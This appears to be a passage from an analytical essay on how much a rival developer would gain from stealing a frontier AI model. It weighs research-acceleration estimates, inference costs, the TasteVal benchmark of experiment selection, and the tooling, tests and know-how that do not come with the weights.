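Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 2 in December 2026, which is well within this range. The estimates in the range slightly understate the full multiplier, because AI was already giving some help before October 2025. They are also very uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

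The rows with a 50 per cent share reflect Tadepalli's objection to METR's estimate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli is concerned about the compute used to test ideas. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for this testing, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share to below half.

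Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the speed of software progress without more compute. If the company also doubled its research compute, doubling labour would be enough. A rival that stole the model could get the extra labour but not the extra chips, so its progress would speed up about 1.5 times, compared with 2 times for the leader.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic has a formal threshold for AI doubling the speed of progress, and said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating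 AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

Whether the figure is 1.9 or 2.1 hardly affects the value of a theft, but whether it keeps rising matters more. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If research did accelerate like this, a model stolen later would go out of date much faster than one stolen today.

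### What this much AI would cost a follower

A follower that used a stolen model as heavily as OpenAI uses its own would need to spend $2,400 per researcher per day, based on median use at list prices. For 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to $600 million, or about 1.2 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. Average use is probably higher than the median because some researchers use the model very heavily, but list prices also include a profit that a follower running the model on its own chips wouldn't pay.

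At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $600 million would pay for about 27,000 of them running all year. A merged Chinese project with half of the chips inside China at the end of 2025 would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents and would need 3 per cent of them. DeepSeek, with about 200,000, would need 14 per cent, more than twice the share that Dean's forecast sets aside for AI researchers. DeepSeek could manage that, but its other work would suffer. A smaller staff would also need less. For now, then, a lack of compute for inference would not stop a follower from giving its researchers as much AI help as OpenAI's get.

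That changes once AIs greatly outnumber people. At $15 per million tokens, $2,400 buys 160 million tokens, enough to keep about eight copies of a model writing all day at 230 tokens a second. A thousand researchers would have the equivalent of 8,000 copies, though this conversion is rough because agents also read a lot of text. At the same price, the 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* would cost about $33 billion a year, two-thirds of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Renting the 400,000 H100-equivalents that Dean assigns to them would still cost nearly $9 billion a year, and DeepSeek doesn't have that many chips.

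Willison (2026) describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use, which rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. By the November report, it had quadrupled again. If it quadrupled twice more, the bill for 1,000 researchers would reach $9.6 billion a year, or about a fifth of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, researchers wanted much more inference because there were more tasks worth giving to the better model. A rival with a stolen model would also want more inference, but would have fewer chips to run it on.

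### TasteVal and a shortage of chips

A stolen model could also help a follower get more out of its experiments. The best measurement of this is *TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, which separates choosing experiments from coding them. The AI model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data or improving an existing model, allows up to 40 hours of computation on a single H100.

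Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding model, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. An AI counted as twice as efficient if it reached in 20 hours a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 a run, against $9,123 for the experts.

At most $100 of that $282 paid for time on the H100, so the AI models' thinking and coding cost more than the experiments did. At one of the leading companies, an experiment that used 1,000 H100s for the same 40 hours would cost $100,000 in chip time, while the thinking behind it might cost little more than before. It would clearly be worth spending a few hundred dollars to avoid a bad experiment of that size.

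On Greenblatt's formula, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient speeds up research by about 1.45 times, and halving the number of chips for experiments slows it to 73 per cent of its original pace. The leader has Opus 5.5, so a follower that also used it but had half the leader's experiment compute would still be behind. That follower would do slightly better than a leader that relied on its best human experts instead of Opus 5.5.

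A fairer comparison is between the stolen model and the one the follower would otherwise have used. *TasteVal* finds that the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the leader's model gets about 2.5 times as much out of each hour of experiments as a model four months older. If the follower had the older model, stealing the leader's would help its experiments as much as 2.5 times the compute, and would speed up its research about 1.5 times. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times.

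The gain might be especially useful to a small developer, because *TasteVal* measures how much time an AI saves on the same hardware. A larger cluster lets a developer run more experiments at once, but a more efficient researcher finishes a series of experiments sooner when each result guides the next. This only helps if the experiments fit on the small developer's chips, and some questions about training very large models need a very large cluster, however well the AI chooses experiments.

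*TasteVal* may also overstate the models' abilities, because its tasks give quick, reliable scores, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had been able to see their scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new invention. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their efficiency.

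*TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on, and other evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but were far behind on concrete approaches.

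Claude did better at smaller decisions within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. A thief might therefore get a model that is excellent at running projects but still needs a good person to choose them.

*TasteVal* applies its trend to the AI Futures Model, assuming that problem selection improves just as fast, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. That assumption looks optimistic given the evidence on problem selection.

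### What does not come with the weights

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes some of what it knows would help a competitor that didn't have its weights. A company about to sell shares also has other reasons to keep its methods confidential, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes METR's visit as taking place while Anthropic prepared to go public.

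A file of weights doesn't include the software that lets a model use tools, the company's internal code, its private tests or the habits of its staff. The software for using tools looks easiest to replace. In *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 did about as well on its own in Claude Code, a tool Anthropic sells, as in the custom setup, and cost about half as much to run. Jaffe and Sherburn also cut one part of their costs by a factor of five with a small change that made better use of stored prompts.

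Opus 5.0 performed statistically on par with Opus 5.5 when software forced it to keep thinking while its experiments ran. A thief without such software might get less from a stolen model than its owner does, but any competent engineering team could write it.

Private tests may be harder to replace. A developer needs a way to tell whether a change has improved its model, and a leading company has spent years building tests that do this. The drop in Opus 5.0's efficiency when it couldn't see its scores gives some idea of how much efficiency a developer might lose with poor tests. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two models this way, and both tried to build their own tests. Opus 5.0 often found suitable public data, but Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real scores badly.

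Internal code would be a more immediate problem. A thief must first get the model running well, and if its chips differ from the leader's, it has to write much of the code for this itself. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. *AI 2027* gives DeepCent a month for this job, but assumes help from Agent-2, which is supposed to be better than OpenAI's agents were in October. Today's agents would need a lot of help from engineers who already knew the chips.

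Staff also have to learn where a model goes wrong. The best human experts in *TasteVal* began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned a bad idea halfway through. A researcher who knows this can ask for smaller experiments and for repeat runs, which reduce the risk of using scarce compute to follow up an improvement that was only noise.

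Chinese developers would already know some of this before a theft. If the American agencies are right that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software, its engineers have already worked with Anthropic's models. That experience would help most with a stolen version of a model they already knew, and less with an unreleased one that worked differently.
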